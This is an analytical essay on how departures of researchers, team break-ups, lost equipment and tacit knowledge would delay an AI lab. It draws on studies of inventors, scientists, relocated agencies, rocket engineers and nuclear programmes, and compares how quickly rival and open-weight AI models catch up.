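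An inventor's death could harm co-inventors for reasons other than the loss of the partnership, such as disruption at the firm. To test this, Jaravel and colleagues looked at 13,828 inventors who had the same employer as the person who died, in firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, but who had never patented with that person. These coworkers' patenting and chances of being employed did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly, perhaps because the death opened up promotions and freed resources.

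They also looked at 11,264 inventors who had worked with the dead inventor's co-inventors but not with the dead inventor. This group showed no measurable change, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a loss more than half as large as the co-inventors'. So the damage did not spread far through the network. The co-inventors' loss was about as large when one partner had worked at a university and the other at a company, so it had little to do with knowledge of a particular employer.

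The average loss did not come only from the deaths of a few brilliant inventors. Co-inventors of very highly cited inventors lost much more, but people also lost income when a partner at their own level of earnings died. Among co-inventors in the bottom quarter of earnings, the loss was around $2,700 a year if the partner had also been in the bottom quarter and around $6,600 if the partner had been in the top quarter, though both figures are imprecise. High earners had no clear loss when a lower-paid partner died.

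The loss was larger when the survivor had shared a higher proportion of their patents with the co-inventor who died, and when the two had worked together for longer and more recently. When Jaravel and colleagues left out patents that the two had filed together, the average fall in the survivor's patents shrank from about 9% to about 3%, so about two-thirds of the loss was joint work that had stopped.

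In the superstar study, by contrast, joint papers made up only about a third of the loss, and the number of papers a collaborator had written with the star made little difference. The most likely explanation is that a star's ideas help even people who rarely work with the star, while an ordinary partner is valuable mainly for the work they do together. An AI lab that loses the person who sets its research direction may lose both the ideas and the joint work, but when a capable engineer resigns, the loss probably falls on the few people who worked with that engineer every day.

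The result for coworkers is especially relevant to how long a lab would be delayed. It implies that an organisation loses less than the sum of its employees' losses, because people outside the immediate team can take over the money, equipment and positions, and in an AI lab they could also take over the experiment compute.

### Losing people and losing buildings

Deaths usually remove one scientist at a time, but the Nazi government's dismissals removed many from the same departments. The economist Fabian Waldinger has studied these dismissals in several papers. According to Jaravel and colleagues, he found in a 2011 study that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. He found no wider loss among colleagues at the same university, matching the result for inventors' coworkers.

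Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, then compared how the dismissals and the Allied bombing of universities during the Second World War affected the output of science departments. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how widely departments differ, while losing 10% of its physical capital reduced it by 0.05. If output followed a bell curve, a department at the 50th percentile would drop to about the 42nd after losing the scientists and to about the 48th after losing the physical capital.

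The effects differed even more in how long they lasted. The damage from the bombing was temporary, but departments that had lost scientists were still producing less decades later. Losing star scientists was especially harmful, partly because they had helped attract other good scientists. This may also explain why a department's output could fall so much when the colleagues who stayed were no less productive. The department lost the papers that the dismissed scientists would have written, and it probably hired weaker replacements.

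These results measure what departments lost, which corresponds to lab delay. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their research in other countries, so science as a whole lost less than the German universities did. The comparison between losing scientists and losing buildings also comes from a time when a physicist or chemist could do excellent work with modest equipment, so the loss of a tenth of a university's buildings in the 1940s is a poor guide to the loss of a tenth of an AI lab's chips.

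More recent evidence complicates the idea that people matter more than equipment. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) examines about a hundred accidents, natural disasters and similar events that damaged laboratories in Europe and North America without killing or injuring anyone. It compares 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists at other institutions. The heads of damaged laboratories published 16% fewer papers, and their output had not recovered even 20 years later. The 16% drop is about twice the drop among coauthors of superstar scientists who died.

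The average combines brief and lasting losses. Scientists who had lost only equipment that anyone can buy were back to normal within about two years. The lasting losses came from things the scientists had made themselves, such as instruments, specimens and genetically modified animals. After a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002, one researcher said that the destroyed genetic strains had taken 14 years to develop and could take as long to replace. Baruffaldi and Gaessler consider their findings consistent with Waldinger's. The brief effect of losing ordinary equipment matches his result, and a whole department can recover by renovating or hiring new scientists, which an individual can't do.

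How long a loss affects research may depend more on whether money can buy a replacement than on whether the loss is a person or a machine. The war in Ukraine has destroyed both human and physical capital. Ganguli and Waldinger found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion, that about 5% of the most prolific were publishing with a foreign affiliation, and that 22% of top universities had suffered physical destruction. Collaboration with Russian scientists also fell by more than 40%. Because these losses happened together, the drop in publications doesn't show how much each one contributed.

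### From university departments to AI labs

Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their results to fields with very large teams or costly, specialised equipment, and they leave open whether the results hold in industrial research. Frontier AI has all three features. Applying these studies to AI labs is therefore a matter of judgement, although one can usually tell whether a given difference makes the estimate too high or too low. For example, studies of deaths overstate the loss to the frontier, because researchers who leave a disrupted team can still join a rival.

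**Small teams** limit the total loss from most departures. Among patents with more than one inventor, teams of two or three are the most common. In Jaravel and colleagues' data, an inventor who died left about three co-inventors, who each filed around 9% fewer patents, so their combined loss was about a quarter of one person's output. The loss was larger for the life-science stars. When one died, 47 coauthors each lost about 5% of their output, which adds up to about two and a half people's output, on top of the star's own. The coauthors' combined loss would be 5% of the output of a group of 50, but only 0.25% of the output of a lab with 1,000 researchers.

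This calculation assumes that a researcher influences no more colleagues in a large lab than in a small one, but someone who decides what the whole lab works on might. If all 1,000 researchers became 5% less productive because the lab had lost its best source of ideas, the loss would equal 50 people's output. So the size of AI labs makes an ordinary resignation matter less than these studies suggest, but could make the loss of a research leader matter more.

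**Fast hiring** also lowers the estimate. A surviving coauthor at a medical school can't just hire a new star, and a university may take years to fill a professorship, but an AI lab with money can recruit in months. However, a new recruit restores general skill more quickly than a working partnership, and most of the loss in the patent data came from losing partnerships. Waldinger's findings on departments are another reason for caution. If good researchers join a lab to work with particular people, losing those people makes the next round of hiring harder, and the loss may last longer than it takes to fill the vacancies.

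**Shared code and records** should reduce an AI lab's loss when a researcher resigns, because the lab keeps them. When the head of a university laboratory dies, the group may break up, and its specialised materials may be of little use to anyone else. The experience of the scientists whose laboratories burned suggests that keeping codified knowledge matters a good deal.

**Compute** matters more for the frontier's recovery than for the disrupted lab's. Outsiders could enter a dead biologist's subfield because they already had laboratories and could apply for grants, but few outsiders can test an idea at the scale of a frontier model. Azoulay and colleagues expect access rules to favour insiders as successors where equipment is scarce and expensive. They partially tested this on the 10% of subfields that depended most on large clinical trials and found effects of similar size, but had too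 little data to be confident. If access to compute keeps newcomers out, progress at the frontier will depend on the few other labs that already have enough. Recovery would then be slower than in biology if those labs were far behind, and quicker if they were close.

Papers and patents are imperfect measures of progress, and the error can go either way. If two groups publish the same idea, both papers count, though progress requires only one of them, so a fall in papers can exaggerate the delay to a capability. But paper counts miss much of what a senior AI researcher does, such as stopping a bad training run before it uses up a month of computing time.

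The timing may also differ in AI. Coauthors' losses took three or four years to become clear, partly because grants and publications are slow. A lab that releases new models every few months would notice a loss much sooner. It might also recover sooner, because AI methods go out of date quickly, so losing knowledge of them matters less in the long run. The permanent losses in these studies are therefore probably a worse guide to AI than the losses in the first few years.

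**Departures in groups** raise the estimate. When one person dies, colleagues can take over some of the work. If several members of a team leave in the same month, fewer people remain who know how to do it. Of the studies here, only Waldinger's on the dismissals covers departments that lost several scientists at once, and those are also the departments where the loss lasted for decades. The dismissed scientists were forced out and often went abroad, so the departments could not easily get them back. An AI lab can sometimes rehire people who have left, or buy the companies they start.

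## What happens when research teams move together or break up

A company's failure is a closer parallel to the break-up of an AI lab than a colleague's death is, because people who lose their jobs at the same company can look for a new employer together. Baghai and colleagues tracked American inventors from 1980 to 2015, including the staff of 951 companies that went bankrupt, and measured how much they lost when their teams split up.

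### Inventors whose employers went bankrupt

Because bankrupt companies may differ from healthy ones in many ways, Baghai and colleagues mainly compared inventors whose employers had already gone bankrupt with inventors whose employers would do so later. They also measured each inventor's team dependence, the share of their earlier patents that they had filed with colleagues at the same company, which averaged 0.5. Everyone at a bankrupt company faced the same budget cuts and uncertainty, so if inventors with high team dependence did worse than those with low team dependence, the most likely reason is that they had lost their teams.

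Many teams of inventors broke up around the time of the bankruptcy. In that year and the next, inventors were about 20 percentage points, or a third, less likely to still work with more than three-quarters of the colleagues they had patented with four years earlier. From the second year on, teams were as stable as before, but many of them were new.

After the bankruptcy, the average inventor filed about 4% fewer patents per year. Inventors who had always patented with colleagues filed 6% fewer relative to those who never had, and their patents received 12% fewer citations each. Inventors who had not relied on colleagues had no clear loss. Most of the extra loss for team inventors disappeared after five or six years, whereas inventors whose partner had died were still well behind after eight.

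These figures leave out inventors who stopped filing patents. Two years after the bankruptcy, inventors who had always patented with colleagues were 12 percentage points less likely to be filing patents than those who never had. Only about two-thirds of all affected inventors were still filing by then, so this loss is proportionally larger than the 6% fall among those who continued. Some who stopped filing may have become managers or started keeping their inventions secret, so patent records probably overstate how many gave up research.

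Baghai and colleagues also tested whether long-serving inventors lost more because their firm-specific skills had become less useful. Any extra loss was too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect of losing a team hardly changed in this test.

The damage depended on what became of the company. The table covers 526 bankruptcies that began as attempts to reorganise.

| Outcome for the company | Cases | Effect on teams | Effect on inventors who relied on teams |
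|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidation | 178 | About 30 percentage points less likely to keep most of the team | About twice the average loss |
| Purchase by another operating company | 91 | Fewer break-ups | No loss |
| Purchase by a financial investor | 36 | No clear difference from other outcomes | No clear difference |
| Survival as an independent company | 221 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

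A buyer can keep a team together by taking over its company, but after a liquidation, colleagues have to arrange to stay together themselves. The closest collaborators were the most likely to do so. Inventor pairs whose share of joint patents was one standard deviation above the mean were about 40% more likely than the average pair to move to the same new employer. Pairs whose joint patents were highly cited were also more likely to move together, which suggests that employers recognise valuable partnerships.

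In an earlier version of the study, summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *Bankruptcy and teams*, inventors who ended up with their old teammates produced more than they had before the bankruptcy. Staying together may not be the only reason. Baghai and colleagues noted there that the better teams may be the ones that survive, or that the new employers may have had more money. Results for acquisitions could have a similar explanation, because companies may choose to buy bankrupt firms with good teams.

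Non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining or founding a competitor, made the losses worse. On a scale of how strictly American states enforce them, California scores zero and Florida nine. In the stricter states, colleagues were less likely to move together, and inventors who relied on teams lost more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, where staff have about as much legal freedom to leave together as anywhere in the United States.

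Colleagues who stay behind may even gain from a departure. *The Effect of Inventor Mobility on Network Productivity* (Sharoni, 2023) identified 49,902 American inventors who moved to another area and compared their former co-inventors with similar inventors whose partners had stayed put. The co-inventors left behind filed about 9% more patents a year. Before the move, 4.4% of them had a collaborator in the place their colleague moved to, and afterwards almost 20% did. The gain was clear only for those who had no collaborators there before, so it probably came from new contacts and ideas. AI labs would get much less of this benefit because people at rival companies can't openly work together, whereas some of Sharoni's movers had stayed with the same employer.

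### Star analysts who changed banks

A researcher who changes jobs also loses the old employer's tools and support staff. Boris Groysberg of Harvard Business School has studied how much this matters for stock analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. He measured their performance using *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual ranking. According to IESE's *Do they stay or do they go?* (2008), a place on that list can add hundreds of thousands of dollars to an analyst's pay.

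In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg and Nanda (2004) followed analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Star analysts who changed banks did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. In the paper's final version, performance fell most among stars who moved alone or to a bank with weaker capabilities. Stars who moved between equally capable banks did worse for two years. Those who took colleagues with them, or went to a stronger bank, had no significant decline. Groysberg (2011) concluded that the organisation often makes the individual successful, rather than the other way round.

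The ranking depends on investors' votes, so it is an imperfect measure of research quality. An analyst who moves to a smaller bank may write equally good reports but lose the sales staff who promoted them to investors. Banks also choose which teams to hire, and probably choose good ones. Still, the results suggest that the effect of a move on an AI researcher depends on both where they go and who goes with them. A researcher who moves alone from a leading lab to a start-up with few chips loses both colleagues and equipment, while a group that moves together to a richer lab may lose very little.

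### The German rocket engineers

In 1945 the US Army began bringing leading members of the team that had built Germany's V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, to the United States. Their leader, Wernher von Braun, had surrendered to American troops in May. The first seven engineers arrived in September, and by the spring of 1946 about 120 were working at Fort Bliss in Texas. Their old research centre at Peenemünde had employed thousands of people, so the Army moved the leading group intact but not the whole organisation.

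The Army also took equipment and written knowledge. It shipped parts for about 100 V-2s from the underground factory where the Nazis had forced concentration-camp prisoners to build them, and it recovered about 14 tons of technical documents that members of von Braun's team had hidden in a mine. In April 1946, only seven months after the first engineers landed, the Army and its contractor General Electric launched a V-2 from the White Sands range in New Mexico.

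The engineers then waited years for a major project. The Army had little money for new missiles after the war, and it used the Germans mostly as advisers on V-2 launches and a small experimental missile. In 1950 it moved them to Huntsville, Alabama, and after the Korean War broke out it asked them to develop the Redstone missile. The Redstone first flew in August 1953, eight years after the first engineers arrived.

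The move itself probably accounts for less than a year of this delay. By the spring of 1946, the engineers had colleagues, documents, rockets and a launch site, but for the next four years they had no major missile to build. Their quick start at White Sands does not prove that they could have designed a new missile straight away, because they were launching one they already knew. They may have spent some of the three years between the start of the Redstone project and its first flight rebuilding an organisation that could develop and manufacture rockets.

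A lack of permission held von Braun's team back again in the mid-1950s. In 1955 the government chose a Navy-led project to launch the first American satellite. By September 1956 von Braun's team had a rocket that could probably have reached orbit with one more small stage, but the team wasn't allowed to try. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Army got approval that November, and its rocket put Explorer 1, the first American satellite, into orbit 84 days later.

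The Soviet Union reached orbit first without most of von Braun's leading engineers. It took other German rocket specialists to Russia in 1946, but kept them away from its main programme and sent them home in the early 1950s. Soviet engineers learned from German hardware, launched a copy of the V-2 in 1948, and then built the much larger missile that carried Sputnik. This is one case, and the Soviet programme had talented engineers of its own. But it suggests that a rival with enough money and a clear mission can overtake a famous team, even one that stays together.

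### Moves that many staff refused

The rocket engineers had strong reasons to go, since their country had lost a war and could no longer build rockets. Staff with other options may refuse to move. In June 2019 the US Department of Agriculture announced that it would move most posts at the Economic Research Service and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture from Washington to the Kansas City area. The first agency studies farming and food, and the second funds university research. Their staff had about four months to decide whether to move.

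More than half of the staff left, according to GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022), a review by the US Congress's audit office. By July 2020 each agency had about 150 permanent staff, down from over 300 in 2016. Government Executive (2023) reported that the Economic Research Service's output of journal articles and research reports fell by half between fiscal years 2018 and 2020. But the service kept up its regular reports on the outlook for crops and livestock, because the law requires them and managers gave them priority. An AI lab short of people might likewise protect its current products at the expense of research.

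At the institute, the median time to process a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. Seven of its eight budget staff left, and first payments on another kind of grant were about two months late, even though a sister agency lent it staff. GAO also reported that hiring suffered because too few managers remained to help choose new staff. Losing a small specialised team can therefore delay work across an organisation, and losing managers can slow the recovery.

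By September 2021, two years after the move, staff numbers and output had largely recovered, but expertise had recovered less fully. Before the move, more than 80% of staff at each agency had worked there for over two years. Afterwards, 66% of staff at the research service and 79% at the institute had been there for two years or less. GAO counted reports and the days taken to process grants, but neither measure shows whether the newcomers' research was as good as their predecessors'.

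The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) lost a larger share of its staff when it moved work from London, mostly to Newport in South Wales, from 2005 onwards. Bean's *Independent Review of UK Economic Statistics*, a 2016 report for the British government, found that only 101 of just over 1,000 London staff chose to move. Close to 90% left within a few years. Much of the skill needed to produce the national accounts, which include GDP, is learned on the job, so new recruits could not replace it quickly.

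Bean judged that the loss of expertise had made British statistics worse over the following decade, though not necessarily permanently. In 2011, for example, ONS reported that construction had grown by 2.3% in a quarter when the correct figure was 0.5%. Someone had copied numbers from the wrong column of a spreadsheet, and a journalist spotted the mistake. A later review attributed it to inexperience. ONS also needed far more people for the same kind of work. Its national accounts staff grew by 58% between 2006 and 2015, compared with an average of 14% in countries that answered both surveys. Most of the extra staff worked on new international standards, which other countries mostly introduced with few or no additional people.

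The move does not explain everything that went wrong. Bean also pointed to changing budgets, old technology and poorly qualified staff. Nearly ten years later, the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation reported some of the same or similar problems in *Conclusions on Data Sources*. But its *Systemic Review of Economic Statistics produced by ONS* traced the more recent failures to choices senior leaders had made over several years. Moving a technical organisation does not have to damage it, either. Bean describes the national weather service's 2003 move to Exeter as a success.

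ONS may have taken longer to recover than the American agencies because it lost more of its experienced people, but the two reviews also measured different things. A new economist can write a report within two years and still miss an implausible growth figure. If AI labs are similar, counting new models or experiments after many researchers leave could make the recovery look faster than it is.

### Whether an AI company could move intact

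In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar it from contracts with the Pentagon and with other defence contractors. Some Europeans suggested that the company might leave the United States. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (March 2026), Leicht argued that it could not leave in the near future.

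The Pentagon's action was an unusual threatened disruption because it was aimed at Anthropic's business rather than its research team. Leicht warned that it could hurt the company's plans to sell shares to the public and its expensive contracts for new computing capacity. A lab that cannot raise money may have to run fewer experiments even if all its researchers stay.

**Chips** are the main obstacle to moving abroad. Leicht wrote that Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into service at one American project, plus more capacity from Google and a separate $50 billion data-centre deal. The European Union's entire public supercomputing network had about 57,000 AI chips, though these differ in power from Amazon's. The EU's planned AI "gigafactories", which are large public computing facilities, would not open before 2028. A company that moved to Europe in 2026 without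 access to its American chips would have had to wait about two years for one to open, and its American rivals would have expanded in the meantime.

A frontier AI company that left the US could not count on renting American chips from abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that renting them would still leave the company under the American government's control. Leicht expects the government would restrict its access. The company could not easily ship chips out either. Under American export rules, moving controlled chips abroad counts as an export even if their owner stays the same, and the president can tighten those rules without asking Congress. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier company would need to move millions. The government could also threaten to cut off foreign chip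 makers from American equipment and software if they supplied the company.

**Capital** would also be hard to move. An emergency-powers law lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreign interests if there is an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Redwood Research expects the government to interpret that condition broadly. Anthropic could lose its American bank accounts and investors, and international banks that do business in the United States would be reluctant to help it. Leicht adds that a move would set back its share sale, which might then raise less money and come after OpenAI's.

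Model weights would be easy to copy but hard to use openly. Redwood Research says the government could block their transfer and prosecute the people responsible. If the company later released a very capable model without having done a large training run, the source would be obvious. Staff could leave the country with their own savings and whatever they remembered, but Redwood Research doubts that this would be enough to compete with American labs. It gives no evidence for this doubt, and whether they could compete depends on how much of a lab's knowledge its staff can reconstruct.

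Legal permission connects these problems. Von Braun's engineers brought documents and rockets because the government that wanted the engineers also controlled where those things went. An American AI company moving abroad would need consent from a government that would probably want it to stay. Redwood Research thinks a president could and would refuse, even if the destination were an ally. This is a forecast, and no frontier lab has tested it. Courts might limit a president's power to block a move, but a company could fall behind while it waited for a ruling.

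Leicht sees more hope in a gradual shift. He wants American developers to put a sizeable minority of their computing and business in allied democracies, so that trouble with one government would do less damage. He thinks Washington might accept this as foreign investment in American companies. Redwood Research, however, expects even a gradual departure to provoke a strong reaction. The two essays are partly about different things, since Leicht recommends a second base abroad, while Redwood Research's essay is mainly about companies trying to escape American control.

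Even with permission, many employees might not go. Most of the staff at the American agencies and almost all of those at ONS in London refused to move within their own countries. AI researchers may care more about their projects than those civil servants did, and a company could pay them well to move. But they could also find similar work at a rival without leaving home. A company that announced a move abroad might therefore split its own team, with some going and others joining competitors.

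Joining a well-equipped rival nearby avoids most of these problems, as the table shows.

| What the team needs | Moving the company abroad | Joining a well-equipped rival nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | Many may refuse to go | Most can move without leaving home |
| Chips | Years of waiting if the government blocks access | Available at once, but shared with the rival's own staff |
| Capital | American banks and investors may be out of reach | The rival already has a budget |
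| Model weights and code | Illegal to take if the government forbids it | The old lab keeps its own, but the team can use the rival's |
| Legal permission | The government can probably refuse | No export permission, and California does not enforce non-competes |

In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened a move of this second kind, saying they might go to Microsoft. The results for bankrupt companies and star analysts suggest that such a team would lose little in the long run if it stayed together and its new employer had good equipment. Its members would still have to learn the rival's code and rebuild anything they could not legally bring, which would probably take months rather than years.

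Even a rich rival might not have enough chips for everyone at first. If a lab with 1,000 researchers took in 500 more without adding compute for experiments, each researcher would have a third less compute. The newcomers' old lab would have too few people to use its chips well. The frontier could slow down until the rival bought more compute or the old lab hired more researchers, even though nobody had left the field.

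## How much research knowledge cannot be written down

When a team joins a rival, it has to leave its code and records behind, and the old lab loses the people who understood them best. Each side's loss depends on how much of the research existed only in people's heads, which nobody has measured inside an AI lab. The best evidence comes from attempts to copy difficult technology from documents and from how quickly other AI labs have caught up with the leaders.

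### Polanyi's idea and the laser builders

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article for the CIA's journal, Dennis explains that Polanyi had a political purpose. He opposed state planning of science, and if researchers' skill was too personal for officials to possess, only researchers could manage research. Historians and sociologists later took up the idea because it described laboratory work well. In the 1930s, for example, physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles. According to Dennis, only people who had already built a cyclotron managed to build one elsewhere, and a leading physicist in Washington hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would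 work.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how this kind of skill spreads. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser it had first run two years earlier. The laser was small and cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days, but a more advanced version could take several weeks. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later those of the five North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. A laser suits such a study because it is easy to tell whether a copy works.

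Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from there. In four of the twelve main transfers of information he mapped, a person moved between laboratories for a long period. One visit was often not enough, so more visits and calls followed.

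One reason was that the experts did not know which details mattered. A Canadian researcher noticed that another laboratory's laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer that everyone had thought unimportant. One British laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the precise shape its source had specified, but another had filed them roughly by hand and an American one had used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that conversation between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

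Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always included enough to show that the lab had done the work, but never enough for others to repeat it. Another scientist admitted to answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing more. They could have written much of this down, and a later article did give detailed drawings and part numbers. Even so, its readers at one American university started by telephoning the authors.

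Collins also mentions that a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. He treats this as a sign that people could reinvent the device without relying on the literature. So people who lacked the tacit knowledge failed to copy the device from documents, but having that knowledge gave the inventors only a short lead over skilled competitors who were already working on the problem.

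### Copying the atomic bomb

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied Collins's idea to nuclear weapons. Their study, later a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, argues that designing these weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge. They suggest that if every country stopped designing them for about two generations, engineers could not simply resume from the documents and would have to reinvent much of the work.

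Their first evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Its founders thought the basic physics was well understood, and an early plan provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. It grew partly because of a decision to purify plutonium there, but also because the engineering turned out to be far harder than the physicists expected.

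MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, reported that weapon designers insisted their computer programs, which had up to a million lines, did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. Dennis writes that even an excellent astrophysicist needs about ten years of training to become one.

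The other evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the American bomb. The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but still took four years to build one, slightly longer than the original project. Britain also took longer, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

Many states acquired the bomb with little direct help, which seems odd if this knowledge is so hard to pass on. By the mid-1990s, five countries besides the United States had tested one, and observers widely agreed that three more had, or once had, the ability to do so. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that these countries mostly reinvented the technology instead of copying it. This defends their claim about tacit knowledge well, but it also means that losing such knowledge seldom prevents anyone from regaining it.

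The Soviet case is also a poor measure of how long relearning takes, because much of the four years went into building an industry to produce fissile material in a country devastated by war. A better example is Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952. Dennis says that its designers had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge and that their first two tests still failed. But they were deliberately trying new designs, which might have failed anyway.

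MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that later weapons programmes know from earlier ones how hard the task is, can borrow skills from related industries, and may find a simpler route. An AI lab that has lost people is better placed than those programmes on each count, because it has done the work before and several rivals employ people with nearly the same skills. Dennis concludes that a weapons programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop. The same is probably true of AI labs.

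### The material called Fogbank

A lab that loses its staff has to repeat its own earlier work, not copy someone else's. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, faced this problem with Fogbank, a classified material made in the 1980s and needed again after 2000. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. The agency had also dismantled its production facilities, except for a small pilot plant. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems with Fogbank cost $69 million.

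Only part of that cost came from lost knowledge. The agency spent $22 million fixing Fogbank production, $23 million developing an alternative material, and $24 million keeping an assembly plant on standby. GAO blamed much of the delay on management. The agency had decided it needed two years to relearn the process, but it opened the new factory about a year late, which halved the time available.

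In an August 2009 statement, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied having lost the recipe but accepted that retirements had made it harder to restore production. It had an obvious reason to deny the loss, so GAO's version is probably more reliable. But both agree that the agency started without the people it needed, and it still recovered. It discovered the faulty batches in March 2007 and was producing good material about a year later, by the spring of 2008. It described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old.

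Using an alternative material is another way to deal with lost knowledge. The agency rejected that option in 2000, partly because its computer models could not show that a substitute would behave the same way. By 2007 the models were good enough to make it worth trying. An AI lab that loses its best expert on a method can likewise switch to a newer method, and it will have that choice more often in a field that changes faster.

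### Four kinds of knowledge in an AI lab

Software makes an AI lab easier to rebuild than a laser laboratory. One British group told Collins that it had built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy failed and the group never understood why. An AI lab can run its old code on the same chips and get nearly the same result. It still needs people to decide what to run next, and some of their knowledge is harder to replace than the rest.

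| Where the knowledge is | Example | How the lab gets it back |
|---|---|---|
| In code, weights and logs | A record showing that a new mix of training data made a model worse at mathematics | Someone reads the records |
| In one person, who could teach it | Which warnings during a large training run are safe to ignore | A handover, or hiring someone who has done the job elsewhere |
| In a team | How the data, hardware and training groups handle a fault halfway through a run | Keeping the group together, or months of working with new colleagues |
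| In nobody who remains, and in no record | Which small result will hold at scale | New experiments |

Code, weights and logs hold most of what a lab needs to reproduce its last model. They are less useful for planning the next one. A log normally records that an experiment failed, but may not include the reason someone expected it to work. Labs can require researchers to keep good notes, which help preserve that reasoning.

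**Knowledge that a person can teach** is the easiest kind to hire for, since every lab that trains large models needs it. Tools also gradually replace some of it. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a way of copying DNA. Early on, each laboratory had one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and users now only need to learn how to operate it. Software for training AI models has replaced some practical skill in much the same way.

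**Knowledge that a team holds** is harder to hire. In a review of Collins's later work, Taber (2013) describes what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society and not to any individual in it. Collins was describing something much larger than a research team, but a team can also know how to do things that none of its members could do alone. For example, the hardware group may know from experience which faults the training group can tolerate, and the training group may know whom to call when something breaks overnight. The losses from team-specific capital in the patent data suggest that this knowledge matters. Redwood Research doubts that remembered expertise could sustain a relocated lab, but this kind of knowledge is the least of the concerns because a team that moves together keeps it. Losing its code and logs would set such a team back much more.

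Much of what researchers mean by judgement is knowledge that a lab can restore only by running experiments. Suppose ten changes each improve a small model, but only two of them would improve a large one. An experienced researcher might narrow the ten to four that include both of the good ones. Without that researcher, the lab would have to test all ten at a larger scale, and would use two and a half times as much compute to find the same two. Unless AI systems can make such judgements, the lab has no quick substitute.

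The remaining staff also learn from running the extra tests. After a few rounds, they will have seen which kinds of result tend to disappear at scale, and the logs will contain more examples. The burden of extra testing is therefore greatest in the first few months. It also falls heavily on the lab's newest research, since few people elsewhere have tried the same thing and the records are likely to be incomplete.

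### How quickly other labs catch up

The history of xAI suggests that little of the leaders' knowledge is impossible to recover. If much of it were, a lab that began without it would stay far behind, however much money it had. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which scores 147.4 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. OpenAI's o3, released less than three months earlier, scores 147.3. So xAI matched one of the best available models in about two years, though OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150, a month later.

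The company may have moved this quickly by using more compute. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, put Grok 4's training compute at more than seven times that of GPT-5. A new lab can use more compute to partly make up for knowing less about which methods work, so the number of months it takes to catch up understates the disadvantage of knowing less.

Meta was faster. The lab it set up in the summer of 2025 released Muse Spark about nine months later, in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the same index, a level that OpenAI and Anthropic had first passed two months earlier. These scores are uncertain by several points, so the two-month gap is approximate. Meta already had data centres, training data and thousands of staff, so it is a good example of how fast a company can rebuild a research team when it has nearly everything else.

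Open-weight models provide a longer record. The strongest ones mostly come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so their lag also roughly measures how far China is behind. Epoch AI has measured this lag with its general index and, in work listed in its *Open-weight models*, with more specialised tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, some of which have private questions.

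| Estimate | What it compares | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | A second general index | 3.4 months, down from almost 10 in December 2024 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
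| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

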